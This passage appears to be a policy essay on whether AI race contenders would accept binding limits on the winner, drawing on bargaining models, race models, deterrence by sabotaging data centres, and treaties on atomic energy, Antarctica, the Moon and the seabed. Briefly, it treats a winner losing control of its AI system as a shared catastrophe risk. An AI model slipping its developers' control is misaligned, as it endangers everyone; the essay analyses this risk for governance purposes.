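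### The objection to binding too early

Signing early means signing before anyone knows much about what AI will make possible. Many people who worry about advanced AI think humanity should put off lasting decisions until it has had time to learn and reflect. Moorhouse considers this the main objection to early deals.

His worry is that signatories will later see that their reasoning was poor from the start. Societies stop children from marrying or signing long employment contracts because children may not understand what they are giving up. Ordinary regret is different. Someone whose house never burns down may wish they had not bought insurance, but buying it was still sensible.

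In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. A government might similarly give away a claim to resources in space because nobody in the negotiation could imagine using them.

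Moorhouse's conclusion that an earlier deal is always better assumes that the contenders learn nothing from waiting about which terms to choose. In an even race, waiting may reduce the surplus only slightly. If a year's news could move the odds from 50% only to 40% or 60%, the surplus would fall from 9,800 to 9,709, about 1%. A year of study might easily improve the terms by more than that. The danger is that a sudden breakthrough could move the odds to 95% before the study is finished, which would destroy more than 60% of the surplus.

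### Safeguards

Moorhouse proposes several safeguards, mostly for deals between individuals. They include testing whether the parties understand what they are signing and capping how much anyone can commit, for example at 10% of their eventual claim on future resources.

A similar cap could work well between states. If the two powers pool only 10% of the prize and split that equally, the winner ends up with 9,500 units and the loser with 500. At even odds and under logarithmic utility, this deal is worth as much to each side as a guaranteed 2,179 units, compared with 100 for the race without a deal. The leader would accept it until its chance of winning reached about 99%, or about 89% under square-root utility. It would stop accepting an even split of the whole prize sooner, at about 92% under logarithmic utility and 70% under square-root utility.

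As one side pulls ahead, it will accept a modest guarantee for the loser for longer than it will accept an equal division, and the guarantee still provides a large part of the benefit. It also leaves most decisions about the future open, which partly answers the objection to binding too early. The guarantee is valuable because it saves the loser from ruin, so it would do much less for contenders that expected a mild defeat.

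Voiding clauses would cancel a deal if it later became clear that one party had badly misjudged the terms, given what it could have known at the time. Courts already release people from contracts they signed under duress or by mistake, though seldom for poor judgement alone. Moorhouse suggests that the parties could let a future AI system decide whether their deal was ill-conceived. A winner that no longer wants to share might claim to have misjudged the terms, so a voiding clause needs a judge that the winner does not control, and the deal itself faces much the same difficulty.

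States could also agree in stages. A first deal might cover only the resources they expect to use within 20 years, with a promise to negotiate the rest near the end of that period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would turn out to be. But if one side has pulled ahead by the time of the review, the new terms will favor it. Both sides would expect this and might race for a stronger position before the first deal expired.

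### Leaving the terms to later judgment

Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed going further in a reply to Forethought and finm's *[Linkpost] Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), the paper's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argued that if the parties can trust some future judge to cancel a bad deal, they might trust that judge with the whole deal. They would agree now only on general principles of exchange and leave wiser people to interpret them fairly. He doubted that anyone yet understands the possibilities well enough to write good terms, and he expected wise deals to look quite different from Moorhouse's examples.

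Agreeing on principles would keep the benefit of signing before anyone knows who will win, without requiring the contenders to know much. But a winner can more easily twist vague terms, or leave them unfinished for years, as happened with Italy's constitutional court. Principles would protect the loser only if the contenders chose the interpreter, and gave it real independence, before they knew who had won.

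A reader of the LessWrong copy of the same post suggested that some parties might not need to sign specific deals. They could instead think the matter through afterwards and compensate whoever had been unlucky, as if they had all bought insurance. Early deals would be a fallback, to be replaced if this worked. The reader admitted that the parties might not all be capable of this by the first crucial moment. A laggard would also be relying on the winner's goodwill, which a binding institution is supposed to make unnecessary.

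Another reader of the Forum post, OscarD, worried that two rival systems would threaten and fight each other as they expanded into space. He preferred a single superintelligence that the United States and China would design together, with some influence guaranteed to each. He also thought the gains from a deal could grow if both governments sincerely believed that careful moral reflection would vindicate their own political system, because each would then expect a jointly designed AI to end up mostly on its side. Confidence about winning the race, by contrast, shrinks those gains.

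Michael Dickens replied that if the two countries were willing to cooperate that closely, they should agree not to build superintelligence until there was a broad consensus on how to do it safely. Such a pause could also ease the conflict between signing early and choosing good terms. If it stopped progress on both sides, each side's odds of winning would stay roughly the same, and they could take time to negotiate without losing much of the gains from a deal. But if one side kept working in secret, the other would be negotiating based on outdated odds.

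## Reasons a clear leader may still accept limits

A contender that is 99% sure of winning has almost no use for insurance. In the logarithmic example, it would demand at least 91% of the prize. It may still accept limits for four other reasons, and a growing lead affects each of them differently.

| Motive | As the lead grows | When the motive disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | Weakens | The leader is sure to win |
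| Shared danger | Persists | The leader thinks it can race safely |
| Fear of attack | Strengthens | Rivals can no longer do serious damage |
| Reassurance | Others fear the leader more but it may need them less | The leader needs nothing from anyone |
| Doubt that the lead will last | Depends on how easily rivals can copy or steal | The lead is secure |

### Shared danger

Insurance protects the loser of a race from the winner, but the race might also end badly for both. For example, the winner might lose control of the system it has built, and being ahead doesn't protect it from that.

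At a 99% chance of winning, the leader's gamble is worth about 9,120 of the 10,000 units. Suppose racing also carries a 10% chance of a catastrophe that leaves both sides with 1 unit. Since 1 unit has a utility of zero, the leader's expected utility falls from 3.96 to 3.564 (0.9 × 3.96), and its gamble is worth only about 3,660 units. A deal that removed the danger would leave a surplus of about 6,300 units instead of 879.

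| Chance of catastrophe | Least the leader would accept | The same without risk aversion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,120 | 9,900 |
| 1% | 8,325 | 9,801 |
| 5% | 5,781 | 9,405 |
| 10% | 3,664 | 8,910 |
| 20% | 1,472 | 7,920 |

Even a leader that is certain to win would accept an equal split if the danger were high enough. The threshold depends heavily on how risk-averse the leader is. It is about 7.5% with logarithmic utility and about 50% without risk aversion.

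The calculation also assumes that the deal removes the danger completely. If the deal only halved the danger, from 10% to 5%, the leader would need about 5,640 units and the surplus would be about 4,360. If the deal made racing no safer, the leader would again insist on 9,120. Shared danger is therefore a reason to sign agreements that reduce it. A leader that could remove the danger by slowing down unilaterally would not need an agreement.

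### When the laggard is the obstacle

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, examines when a frontrunner and a laggard would both pause work on superintelligence. In its model, each either pauses, which makes its system completely safe, or races, which makes it faster but brings a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. The 15% is an assumption loosely based on surveys of AI researchers.

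A safe win is worth 1 to a state, and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. A catastrophe gives both states a payoff of −*C*. In the model, *C* can exceed 1, because extinction could be much worse than losing to a rival.

If *W* is 1, losing is worth nothing. With the preprint's lower setting for uncertainty, a state whose rival is pausing will also pause when

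*C* > 5.18 × (rival's chance of winning if both pause) − 1.

The next table applies this formula, and a similar one for a state whose rival is racing.

| Frontrunner's chance if both pause | Frontrunner pauses if the laggard does | Frontrunner pauses even if the laggard races | Laggard pauses if the frontrunner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 | *C* above 1.6 |
| 80% | *C* above 0.04 | *C* above 2.9 | *C* above 3.1 |
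| 90% | Always | *C* above 1.0 | *C* above 3.7 |
| 99% | Always | Always | *C* above 4.1 |

In the insurance theory, the leader refuses to sign, but in this case the laggard refuses. A frontrunner with a 90% chance of winning gains little by racing while its rival pauses, because its chance rises only to 98% and it takes on a 15% risk of catastrophe. The laggard gains more, because racing while the leader pauses can raise its chance from 10% to 33%.

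A lead can also make a pause more secure. If *C* is 5, two evenly matched states might both pause, or both race because neither trusts the other. But if the frontrunner has a 90% chance of winning, it will pause whatever the laggard does, and the laggard's best reply is to pause too.

However, the pause in this model does not protect the loser. Both states keep their original chances of winning, and the winner still gets its full advantage. A leader could accept such a pause while rejecting every limit on what it does after winning.

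A leader that fears a catastrophe may accept limits on its own future power in order to persuade a reluctant laggard to stop racing. If a binding institution reduced the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7, a laggard facing a 90% favourite would pause once *C* passed 2.3 instead of 3.7. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a similar result by Stafford and Trager, in which a leader whose rival is not too close has an incentive to share some technology in exchange for the rival leaving the race.

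### Two kinds of doubt

According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is feasible makes a pause easier. The model does show that moderate uncertainty helps, but one of the two states always wins in its formulas, so the uncertainty is about who will win rather than about feasibility. The uncertainty setting controls how much a lead or a shortcut improves a state's odds. Doubling it turns a 90% favourite into a 75% favourite and lowers the laggard's threshold from 3.7 to 1.6.

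Doubt about whether superintelligence can be built, by contrast, does not move the model's thresholds. Suppose there is only a 50% chance that anyone can build it, and that racing and pausing lead to the same result if nobody can. The expected gains and the expected dangers of racing both halve, so the thresholds stay the same. The model leaves out the expense of racing. If racing were expensive, this doubt would favour a pause, since a state might not want to pay for a project that could be impossible.

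A clear leader could doubt that superintelligence is possible and still not need insurance against losing the race, because it might be sure that no rival would build it first.

### How a lead affects caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) is an early model of the same trade-off. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows the team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, and its safety level is the probability that it avoids a disaster. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

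With two teams that know each other's capabilities, the laggard cuts its safety until winning would be no better than letting the leader win. The leader only has to stay ahead of that, so it can afford a safety level of

lead ÷ enmity,

up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, a lead of 0.1 leaves a 90% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.8 leaves a 20% chance.

Making capabilities public can raise the danger in a close race, but it lowers the danger when one team has a clear lead. Suppose two teams' capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1 and neither team knows even its own. At full enmity, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If both capabilities become public, the average lead is one-third and the average chance of disaster rises to 67%, because most pairs of teams discover that they are close and cut corners. But public knowledge makes the race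 safer whenever the lead is more than 0.5.

The model also assumes that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so that a weaker state sometimes wins. It finds that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead almost guarantees victory. Otherwise, the danger avoided when states learn that they are far apart outweighs the danger added when states learn that they are close.

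In later models, the effect of a lead also depends on hostility. Emery-Xu and colleagues report an earlier model in which a larger gap lowers the risk between states with little enmity but raises it between bitter enemies. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. A leader facing such a rival is freer to be careful.

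An experiment gives some support to the idea that the side behind takes more risks. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired 338 people who repeatedly chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Players who were ahead tended to choose the unsafe move less often, and those who were behind more often. The evidence is fairly weak because the researchers looked for this pattern only after their planned hypotheses had failed, and the effect was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. The unsafe move also endangered only the player who made it, so the experiment doesn't test how people behave when the danger is shared.

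These models mostly let each side choose once. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster can occur that permanently ends both firms' profits. When the leader is only slightly ahead of safety research, it may stop until the research or its rival catches up. When safety research is far behind, the leader keeps racing, because it would lose too much growth by waiting and the danger would not end soon enough.

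The leader's choice also depends on what it expects its rival to do. In one example, a firm with a small lead gets a payoff of 0.3396 if it slows down temporarily while its rival never does, and 0.3448 if it races immediately, so it races. With the same danger and profits, both firms could restrain themselves permanently if each expected the other to slow down once they were level.

Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. If firms can hide new systems for a while, one of them can build a lasting lead before the other reacts, and if the delay is long enough, restraint may break down. Information is useful here because it exposes cheating, whereas in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model rivals mainly learn from it how close they are.

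### The threat of attack

A leader may also hold back because a desperate rival could attack it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang based a deterrence proposal on this risk in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) and called it "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In Fudenberg and Koh's summary, the threat of sabotaging or destroying a rival's data centres might sustain cooperation between the United States and China.

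The logarithmic example shows why the threat becomes more believable as the lead grows. Suppose the laggard can attack the leader's data centres. If the conflict stays limited, the attack restores even odds. If it becomes a full war, both sides end up with 1 unit. A laggard facing a leader with probability *p* of winning should attack when

risk of full war < 2*p* − 1.

The laggard would accept a risk of up to 20% against a rival with a 60% chance of winning, and up to 80% against a rival with a 90% chance, because it then has little to lose.

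If the risk of full war is 50%, the laggard attacks once the leader's chance of winning passes 75%. The leader's gamble is worth about 1,000 units just below that point but only 10 just above it. The leader would then accept almost any deal, or keep its lead small enough to avoid provoking an attack.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a state would see a rival's superintelligence project as a threat to its existence unless the state didn't understand what was at stake, the project stayed secret, or the race was close enough that the state still hoped to win. They think secrecy is unlikely because the project would be so large. A state that attacked the project might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of containing the conflict. *Against racing to AGI* argues that states cannot currently prevent such attacks by a well-resourced adversary.

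This motive lasts only until the leader finishes a system that could defeat an attack. A leader might therefore hide its progress, spread out its data centres or hurry to finish the system. The laggard may also misjudge how far ahead the leader is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals can easily disagree about the balance of power. It also warns that fear of a first strike, even if unjustified, could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

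Deterrence could push a leader towards an agreement with inspections, which would reduce the chance of a mistaken attack. But this threat comes from states, so a leading company might fear a foreign government but has little reason to fear that a smaller company will bomb its data centres.

### Limits as reassurance

*Against racing to AGI* describes a preventive war as especially plausible if the leader can't credibly promise not to dominate its rivals. Pre-commitment could make that promise credible. A leader might accept limits because others will cooperate with it only if they feel safe.

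The legal scholars William Landes and Richard Posner applied this idea to courts in 1975. As Ginsburg explains their theory, interest groups value a law more if they expect it to last. Independent judges can stop later politicians from departing from the original bargain, so today's politicians can get more in return for passing the law. They therefore support independent courts whether or not they expect to lose office.

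Critics objected that a later legislature could repeal the law, and that the legislature controls the judges' pay and budget. Ginsburg thinks courts alone can't solve this problem for ordinary laws. A constitution is harder to change, so a commitment written into one is more believable.

The pre-commitment theory predicts stronger limits under a dominant party, because such a party has more of other people's fears to calm, while the insurance theory predicts weaker ones. Ginsburg's results for post-communist countries weakly favoured insurance. But when Kim and Nolette used constitutional texts, they found a link between dominant parties and new courts, which fits pre-commitment better.

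Suppose an AI leader that joined an institution would lose 10 units of value if it won the race, and other contenders would give it chips, customers or political support worth 15 units in return for joining. A leader with a 50% chance of winning expects to lose 5 units, and one that is certain to win expects to lose 10, so both should join. The leader that is certain to win should refuse if the others' cooperation is worth less than 10 units to it, however frightened they are. A leader that still depends on foreign chip factories is therefore more likely to accept limits than one that has built its own.

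*After Victory* (2001), by the political scientist John Ikenberry, makes a similar argument about countries that win major wars, comparing the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945. A victor can dominate the weaker states, abandon them, or join them in institutions that restrain its own power. Restraint makes the weaker states less afraid and more willing to accept the order the victor prefers, so the victor doesn't have to constantly force them to obey.

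Ikenberry argues that a more dominant victor has more to offer and is better able to shape the institutions. He also argues that democracies make more believable promises because outsiders can observe and influence their politics. He considers the American settlement after 1945 the most developed example. His account, like pre-commitment theory, predicts that a clear winner may accept more limits than a narrow one.

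The comparison with AI is weakest if one contender gains a decisive strategic advantage. The United States in 1945 was much stronger than its allies, but it still needed their armies, territory and markets. A contender with a decisive advantage in AI might be able to replace much of that help with its own AI systems and weapons. Weaker states would then want reassurance even more, but would have little to offer in exchange.

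In Ikenberry's account, victors also know that their power will eventually decline. They build institutions while they are strong so that rules they like will still be in force when they are weaker.

### Doubt that the lead will last

A leader that expects to finish first might still fear being overtaken later, which gives it a reason to accept limits as insurance. This motive can remain even after the first winner is known.

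Suppose the leader has a 99% chance of finishing first, but its rival then has a 20% chance of copying its work, overtaking it and taking the whole prize. The leader's chance of keeping the prize is only about 79%, so the least it would accept falls from 9,120 units to about 1,470. If the rival would only draw level and take half the prize, the leader would still insist on about 7,950. The risk of being overtaken therefore gives the leader a much stronger reason to sign than the risk of having to share.

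*Against racing to AGI* gives several reasons why leads may be fragile. Rivals can steal a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The paper puts AI companies' cybersecurity at about level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five would stop a priority operation by a well-resourced state. Rivals can also train their own systems on a leading model's answers. And catching up may be easier than pushing further ahead if extra computing power and data bring ever smaller improvements.

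A leader with a fragile lead might rush to turn it into permanent control instead of negotiating, especially if it expected its rivals to do the same. This is less tempting if no brief advantage would be large enough to secure that control. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that dominance might require a system many steps ahead of everyone else's, in which case a leader one step ahead would have to live with its rivals for some time.

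A leader can also guard its models better instead of signing an agreement. Good security protects dangerous systems from thieves, but it also makes the lead last longer, so the leader has less reason to accept limits.

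## Treaties that states made before and after a technological winner was known

States are a harder test of the insurance motive than political parties, because no court has authority over them. If states have accepted limits on a new technology because they feared losing the race for it, AI contenders might do the same. Between 1945 and 1994, states tried to agree on rules for atomic energy, Antarctica, the Moon and the deep seabed, and the winner was much clearer during some of these negotiations than others.

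### The veil of uncertainty

The political scientist Oran Young studied how states agree on rules for shared resources and the environment. His *The politics of international regime formation* (1989) calls this process institutional bargaining. His *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991) distinguishes a "veil of uncertainty" from Rawls's veil of ignorance. States behind a veil of uncertainty know who they are, but they find it hard to predict how a set of rules will affect their interests over time.

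Young took the term "veil of uncertainty" from the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan, who argued that people are less certain how a rule will affect them when it is more general and lasts longer. A country probably knows whether it would gain from next year's cod quota, but it is much less sure who would gain from a rule covering all fishing for fifty years. It therefore has more reason to want the longer, broader rule to be fair.

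One objection is that uncertain states may prefer to wait until they know more. Whether waiting helps depends on what they expect to learn. Suppose each state is equally likely to gain 30 units from a treaty or lose 20, so signing now is worth 5 on average. If both will gain or both will lose, each should wait and sign only if the treaty proves good, which is worth 15 on average. But if one will gain and the other lose, waiting is worth nothing because the loser will refuse to sign, so both should sign now.

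Negotiators usually have a reason to sign a treaty early, because they don't know who will benefit from it, and a reason to wait, because they don't know whether the treaty is any good.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States ended the Second World War as the only country with atomic bombs, but many of its officials expected that monopoly to end. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, report that Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who helped run wartime science policy, advised in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. In early 1946 the Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated that a great power would need five to seven years to do so with outside help, or fifteen to twenty without it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

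As the insurance theory predicts, the Joint Chiefs argued that American pre-eminence would wane, so the United States should push for international control before others had the bomb. They also thought that atomic weapons would do the most damage to countries with concentrated industry, such as their own. Yet in the same memorandum they warned against hurrying and opposed any exchange of information about raw materials for the time being.

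Whether control was worth having could easily depend on when a rival was expected to get the bomb. Suppose the United States would lose 40 units when a Soviet bomb arrived, control would prevent this, and giving up American bombs would mean losing 20 units now. Suppose also that a future loss counts 5% less for each year of delay. Control is then worth having if the Soviet bomb is expected in five years, since the loss counts as about 31 units, but not if it is expected in twenty, since the loss counts as only about 14.

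Some of the people involved fit this pattern. Bush drafted a plan for international control in November 1945. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, opposed control and thought Soviet industry was much too backward to catch up quickly. But Groves also believed that no country could safely give up the bomb until war had been outlawed, so his forecast may not have been the reason he opposed control.

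In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, Stimson (1945) argued for an early offer to the Soviet Union. He guessed that the Soviets would need four to twenty years to build a bomb, and thought the exact number mattered less than whether they would then be willing partners. He wrote that negotiating with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip" would only make them more suspicious. He accepted that an offer might help them get a bomb a little sooner.

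*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* of March 1946, the official plan that followed, was much more guarded. Written mainly by consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, it proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and every plant able to make bomb material. The authority would distribute these plants among countries so that none had a clear advantage if the system collapsed. But the existing plants would remain in the United States during the transition, and the consultants pointed out that an early breakdown would leave their country in a favourable position.

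Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had appointed to represent the United States, toughened the terms and presented them to the United Nations in June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a plan that reversed the order.

| Proposal | First step | When American bomb-making stops | Punishment of violators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimson, September 1945 | A direct agreement with the Soviet Union and Britain | At the start, if the others also hold back | Not specified |
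| Baruch, June 1946 | A charter for the authority, then a survey of uranium and thorium | Once the system of control is working | Swift, with no veto in the Security Council |
| Gromyko, June 1946 | A ban on making and using atomic weapons | When the ban takes effect, with stocks destroyed within three months | Left to each country's own laws |

In his 1946 speech, *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch promised that the United States would disclose more as each stage began. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this order as a hidden American veto, because the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its resources early, while the United States could still abandon the process having given up very little. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made the same criticism at the time. He said the Soviets had only two cards to play, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium, and under the plan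 they would have to show both.

Gromyko's sequence had the opposite fault. He wanted to consider controls only after the ban was in force, according to OSTI's *International control*, a US government history. If the process had broken down after three months, the United States would have had no bombs and no reliable way of knowing how far the Soviet project had progressed.

The Soviet Union refused limits even though it was behind, whereas insurance theory suggests that the side behind should want them most. One reason is that the limits would have given it little protection. Inspectors could have found targets for an American attack, and a Soviet scientific adviser expected the international authority to be American in practice. Soviet leaders also expected to catch up. *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a 1946 newspaper report, records Gromyko's argument that no country or group of countries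 could keep the secret indefinitely.

Soviet records suggest that better terms might not have helped. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables in which foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov asked Stalin for permission to propose special inspection bodies within the Security Council system. Stalin agreed in November 1946. But in August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up.

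American support was also fading. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by the middle of 1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had and was negotiating for propaganda. In December, ten members of the UN commission voted for the plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 100 in 1949.

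American officials stated an insurance motive while they were ahead. They had already finished first, so their fear was that the lead would end. But they also tried to keep that lead until the deal would come into force, which made the offer much less attractive to the only country whose consent really mattered.

Zaidi and Dafoe think international control of nuclear weapons might have succeeded in very different circumstances. One of these is military parity, because two equal powers could more easily have found a symmetrical bargain. They also doubt that the Soviet Union would have tolerated inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States. Proposals for verifying AI agreements face a similar difficulty.

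### Antarctica

By the 1950s seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. In 1952 Argentine forces fired over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the claims, and each reserved the right to make its own.

In 1958 President Eisenhower invited the eleven other countries doing research in Antarctica to negotiate, and all twelve signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959. They banned military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions there, but left their territorial disputes unresolved. Under Article IV, no country gives up an existing claim or may make a new one, and nothing a country does while the treaty is in force strengthens or weakens its case.

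The signatories of the Antarctic Treaty could send observers to any station at any time. The Soviet Union had resisted foreign inspectors in 1946, but it accepted them in Antarctica, where it had very little to hide.

Nobody knew in 1959 what minerals lay under Antarctica's ice or who would be able to extract them, so the veil of uncertainty seems to fit the case well. But the signatories did not give this uncertainty as their reason. The preamble is about peace and scientific cooperation, and the treaty doesn't mention minerals. Moorhouse's view that the same uncertainty partly explains the thirty-year review is plausible, but the text gives no reason for the clause.

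The treaty also carried almost no premium. Argentina and Britain simply postponed the question of who owned the territory.

Some of the uncertainty lifted later. In 1973 a drilling ship found traces of natural gas beneath the Ross Sea, and the members of the Antarctic Treaty spent much of the 1980s negotiating rules for mining. They finished a convention in 1988, but Australia and France refused to join it, largely on environmental grounds. Members could first demand a review of the treaty in 1991, but none did, and that year they signed a protocol that banned mining.

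Antarctica therefore offers some support for Young's idea, since states reached an agreement while its effects were hard to predict and kept it when they knew more. It is weaker evidence about a race, because no country came close to winning Antarctica, so none had to decide whether to honour the limits after pulling ahead.

### The Moon

The Outer Space Treaty is closer to the AI case, because two rivals were racing to the same place. It forbids countries from claiming the Moon or other celestial bodies. It also bans nuclear weapons in orbit and military bases on the Moon. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in January 1967, two and a half years before anyone walked on the Moon.

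By the time the two countries signed the Outer Space Treaty in January 1967, the United States had taken the lead from the Soviet Union. The UN General Assembly had first endorsed the treaty's ban on national claims in space in December 1961, eight months after the Soviet Union put the first person into orbit. By the end of 1966, American crews had flown ten Gemini missions in under two years, while no Soviet crew had flown since March 1965. Both countries had landed uncrewed probes on the Moon. The United States looked more likely to land people first, but it could hardly be certain. A fire killed three astronauts during a test of the first crewed Apollo spacecraft on the day the treaty was signed.

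President Johnson called for a treaty in May 1966 and said there was no time to lose. He wanted to prevent political conflict over space and to ensure that astronauts from the United States and other countries could explore the Moon freely. The second aim is close to a stated insurance motive, because free access would have protected the United States if the Soviet Union had arrived first. However, Johnson did not say that he feared losing, and he had reason not to say so while his government was spending billions of dollars to win.

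The United States kept to the treaty after winning the race to the Moon. The Apollo 11 astronauts planted an American flag when they landed in July 1969, and Congress specified later that year that such flags were not a claim to territory. But the United States gave up very little by keeping to the treaty. Nobody could have settled or defended a piece of the Moon, and the prestige of arriving first did not depend on owning it. Bombs in orbit also had few advantages over missiles on the ground.

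States found it harder to agree on anything that might be worth money. The Moon Agreement of 1979 declared the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind and called for an international system to govern mining once it became feasible. Neither superpower joined. In 2015 the US Congress passed a law letting American companies own what they extract in space, on the view that the 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids owning the ground but not what comes out of it. A general rule agreed early may survive, but a leading state can still interpret it narrowly once it knows where its interests lie.

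### The deep seabed

In the 1960s, engineers thought that lumps of manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt on the ocean floor might soon be worth mining. Most developing countries had no means of mining them. In 1967, Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, proposed that the seabed beyond national limits belong to all mankind.

In 1970 President Nixon proposed that countries give up their claims to the seabed beyond a depth of 200 metres and let an international body regulate mining there. By 1982 American firms were among the leaders in seabed mining technology, and President Reagan refused to sign the resulting treaty, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.

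This looks much like the case of the Italian Christian Democrats, who wanted a constitutional court before their victory and delayed it afterwards, but the resemblance is only partial. Nixon also wanted to stop coastal states from extending their claims and restricting the American navy. Reagan's later administration disliked international regulation more strongly, and the terms he considered were quite different from Nixon's.

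Under the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention, an International Seabed Authority would license mining and run its own mining company, the Enterprise. The convention could require private firms to sell the Enterprise their technology. It also limited how much metal miners could produce. After fifteen years of commercial mining, a large majority of members could change the rules without the consent of the rest.

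One provision deliberately created uncertainty. A company had to apply for an area big enough for two mines and divide it into halves of equal estimated value. The authority then chose which half to reserve for the Enterprise or for developing countries. Because the company did not know which half it would get, it had little to gain from dividing the area unfairly. Negotiators can therefore make a leader take one decision without knowing which outcome it will get, even when everybody knows who the leader is.

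Reagan objected that the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea would discourage seabed mining, give the United States too little influence, and allow amendments to bind it without the Senate's approval. These objections concerned the burdens the convention would place on the United States. He did not argue that American firms might fall behind and need its protection. The United States voted against the convention in April 1982, along with Israel, Turkey and Venezuela, while 130 countries voted for it. Britain and West Germany also declined to sign.

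By 1990 metal prices were lower than mining companies had hoped, commercial mining looked decades away, and governments had come to favor free markets more. The UN Secretary-General opened new talks with the countries that had stayed out of the treaty. The resulting 1994 agreement removed the production limits and the requirement to sell technology. It also guaranteed the United States a seat on the authority's council if it joined, and let small groups of members with similar interests block decisions.

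The United States signed the new agreement, but the Senate has not approved it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under a 1980 American law, which does not require the authority's consent. A technological leader may therefore get most of the changes it wants and still not join the institution.

### Fear, prestige and the size of the prize

Fear of war partly explains at least three of the cases. It gave governments a reason to keep soldiers out of Antarctica and bombs out of orbit. In 1946 it was a reason both for and against an agreement. Stimson wanted one because he feared an arms race, while the Soviet Union had reason to fear that inspections would help an attacker. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb programme, similarly attributes the American refusal to disarm first to the threat that Soviet troops posed to eastern Europe.

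Prestige explains some of the offers better than it explains the agreements. In *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*, Truman treated the ten votes for the plan as a tribute to its fairness. A leading state can gain that kind of credit from a proposal it expects its rival to reject, so an offer of limits is weaker evidence of its motives than an agreement it keeps.

The biggest difficulty is that the treaties states signed most readily also required them to give up the least. The table sorts the cases by how clear it was who was leading and by how much the leader seemed to be giving up.

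| | Little to give up | Much to give up |
|---|---|---|
| No clear winner yet | Antarctica, 1959: signed and kept. The Moon, 1967: signed and kept | None of these cases |
| A clear leader or leading group | The seabed, 1994: revised to suit the leaders, but not ratified by the United States | Atomic weapons, 1946: no agreement. The seabed, 1982: rejected by the United States |

Uncertainty might explain why states agreed to treaties before a winner was known, but so might how little they had to give up. A convincing test would need a case in which the prize looked enormous and nobody knew who would win it, which is how many AI contenders would describe their own race. None of the cases here meets both conditions. The race to the Moon comes closest, but the only valuable prize was the prestige of getting there, and states could still compete for that under the Outer Space Treaty.

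How some cases are classified is also debatable. In 1982 only people who believed the more optimistic forecasts expected the seabed to be very valuable, and calling the Moon race open in 1967 understates the American lead. Reclassifying either case would change the pattern, as would adding other treaties. These four are famous, and three produced lasting institutions, whereas negotiations that never started leave few records to compare.

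Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the atomic episode is a single observation, and that one large shock could have changed its outcome. They recommend studying how decision-makers reasoned along the way instead of relying on the outcome. By that standard, the American memoranda of 1945 and 1946 are the strongest evidence, because officials wrote privately that the American atomic monopoly would not last and that they should bargain before it ended. The treaties on Antarctica and the Moon contain no comparable record of a fear of losing, so the insurance motive remains a later interpretation of them.

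## How open the AI race is and what the contenders have signed

The insurance theory predicts that contenders will accept limits on the winner while each might still lose. Several American companies are close together in the race with one another, but in the race between countries, American models have been ahead of Chinese ones since 2023. If the theory is right, the companies should be fairly willing to sign limits on whoever wins, and the American government should be less willing.

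### Who is ahead

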